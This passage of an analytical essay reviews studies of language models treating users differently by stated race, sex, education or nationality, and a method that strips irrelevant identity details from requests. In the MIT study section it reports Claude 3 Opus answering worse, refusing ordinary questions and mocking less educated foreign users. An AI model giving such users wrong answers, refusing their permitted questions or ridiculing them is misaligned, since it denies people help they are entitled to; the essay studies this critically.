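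Tan and colleagues prompted the models for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and then stated the student's race or sex, so a model could reasonably infer that the information mattered. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if a school's software passed student records to a model, a scenario they consider realistic. When they used only names instead of descriptions, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

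The measure is also partly circular, because the researchers chose the words from the same comments in which they counted them, so chance may explain some of the differences. Choosing the words from comments on half the essays and counting them in comments on the other half would avoid this. The larger effects would probably remain, but the smallest, for girls, is less certain. The lists for race and sex also depended heavily on the assignment, with only 24% to 38% of the top words the same for both assignments. And a word count doesn't measure how much useful criticism a student lost, or whether the student's next draft was worse.

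### Wrong answers, refusals and mockery

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara at MIT measured substance more directly, by marking answers right or wrong (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, 2024; presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026). They used 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. They put a short user autobiography before each question and compared the answers with those to the question alone. One user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. Another, Alexei, came from a "small village in Russia", had little schooling and wrote in broken English.

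Such biographies differ in many ways at once. For a more careful comparison, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that used very similar language, listed identical hobbies and differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
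|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

Claude's score fell by more than 25 points when the Iranian user had less education, but by only 2.4 points when the American user did. This difference is unfair under either standard, because a less educated user may want a simpler explanation but still wants a correct answer.

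The evidence on the other two models is weaker. Llama did worse with the educated American than with the less educated one, so much of its decline seems to come from having any biography in the prompt. GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, but with another set of biographies it scored 2 to 3 points lower for less educated users than with no biography, whether they came from the United States, Iran or China.

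Some of the errors were refusals, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right option. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from educated foreign users and 3.6% with no biography. *Study*, MIT News' summary of the research, reports that "the models" refused less educated foreign users more often, but only Claude refused their questions more often than questions without a biography.

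The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking. If the share was the same for foreign users, about 5% of all replies to them were condescending refusals. Claude declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, and suggested a subject closer to the user's interests, such as fishing. It had answered the same question correctly for other users.

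Some of the replies suggest that Claude misunderstood the biography. One began with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English" and went on to talk about "my village". Claude seems to have treated Alexei as a character to play, so the intended synthetic user became an assigned persona. That may explain the mockery, but a real user would find it no less insulting. Another reply correctly answered "bar graph" but ended "Hope this help, my friend!" It shows that tone alone can be disrespectful, and that convergence can turn into ridicule. (If the researchers took all their examples from refusals, they had counted at least one correct answer as a refusal.)

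Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies caricature people and that users rarely introduce themselves this way. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the choice of model affected unwarranted refusals more than the persona did. Newer model families mostly refused less, but newer versions of Gemma refused more. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared replies to the same factual questions across 100 personas representative of the US population. Models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, but such scores can't show whether any persona got a worse answer.

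### Would users notice, or mind?

Research on libraries suggests that a librarian's manner matters to users. Kwon and Gregory (2007), in *The Effects of Librarians' Behavioral Performance on User Satisfaction*, compared 422 chats with users' survey answers. Matteson, Salamon and Brewster concluded in a review of research on library chat that users were significantly more satisfied when librarians used their name, listened carefully, searched for or with them, and invited them to come back. These are associations, and may be partly because librarians are friendlier when a search goes well.

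Some evidence also suggests that people like machines to adapt to them. Giles and Gardikiotis cite studies in which users preferred assistants that adjusted to their speed and habits, and older people wanted voice robots to match their rate of speech. In an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, people gave more favourable ratings to robots that adapted too much than to robots that adapted too little. This supports some adjustment, but it doesn't justify adjusting to race or sex. A change in a robot's manner of speaking is also much larger than a change from "Hello" to "Dear", and the findings don't show whether a reader would notice the greeting or think less of the service because of it.

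A preference shared by most of a group doesn't settle whether a difference in tone is fair. If 70% of outside users prefer an informal reply, a model that writes informally to all of them will disappoint the other 30%. Giles and Gardikiotis distinguish personalisation, in which a system adapts without the user's involvement, from customisation, in which the user chooses. They cite Sundar and Marathe's proposal that people with more digital experience prefer customisation and people with less prefer personalisation. For tone, customisation seems fairer. A library could let users choose between brief and detailed replies, or formal and informal ones, and treat everyone who makes the same choice alike. It would still need a good default for people who don't choose.

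### Removing irrelevant identity details

Another remedy is to keep irrelevant information from reaching the model. In July 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, presented a method that works in three steps:

1. Software finds statements of identity in the request, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer.
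2. A model rewrites the request without the irrelevant statements, and the rewritten request goes to the model that answers it. "As a high school student, I wonder which European countries use the euro" becomes a plain question about the euro.
3. If the operator wants personalisation, a model adapts the style of the answer to the user. A further check then compares the meaning with the neutral answer, and the user gets the neutral answer if they differ.

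They tested the first two steps on Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, with 18 stated identities and four benchmarks covering facts, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and unsafe requests. They measured bias as the average distance between the score for each identity and the mean score for all 18. They report that the method reduced this bias by 66.3% on average, though the results for the twelve combinations of model and benchmark give about 65%. Telling the models to ignore identity was unreliable, and on unsafe requests it increased the bias of all three.

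The original differences were mostly small, with an average distance of less than one percentage point in ten of the twelve combinations. The reduction is also unsurprising, because prompts that differ only in identity become nearly identical once the identity is removed. Whether the method removes the right details matters more. It agreed with human judgement on 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions, implying six disagreements. It wrongly removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, and wrongly kept "I am a full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to.

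Relevance is fairly easy to judge for questions like these, because each has an objective answer. It is harder to judge when a student with a learning disability wants comments on an essay, or when an outside user asks about a database. Zhang and colleagues exclude subjective questions for this reason, and they don't address identity that a model infers from writing style. Their third step raises the fairness question again, because someone has to decide that a high school student should get simpler language than a user with a PhD.

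For a library's greetings, it would be enough to remove the signature, have the model write only the body of the reply, and add the same greeting and closing to every email, which is a simpler remedy. The library could still tell the model the user's role when the answer depends on it, as with loan periods, but a member of staff would have to decide which questions require it.
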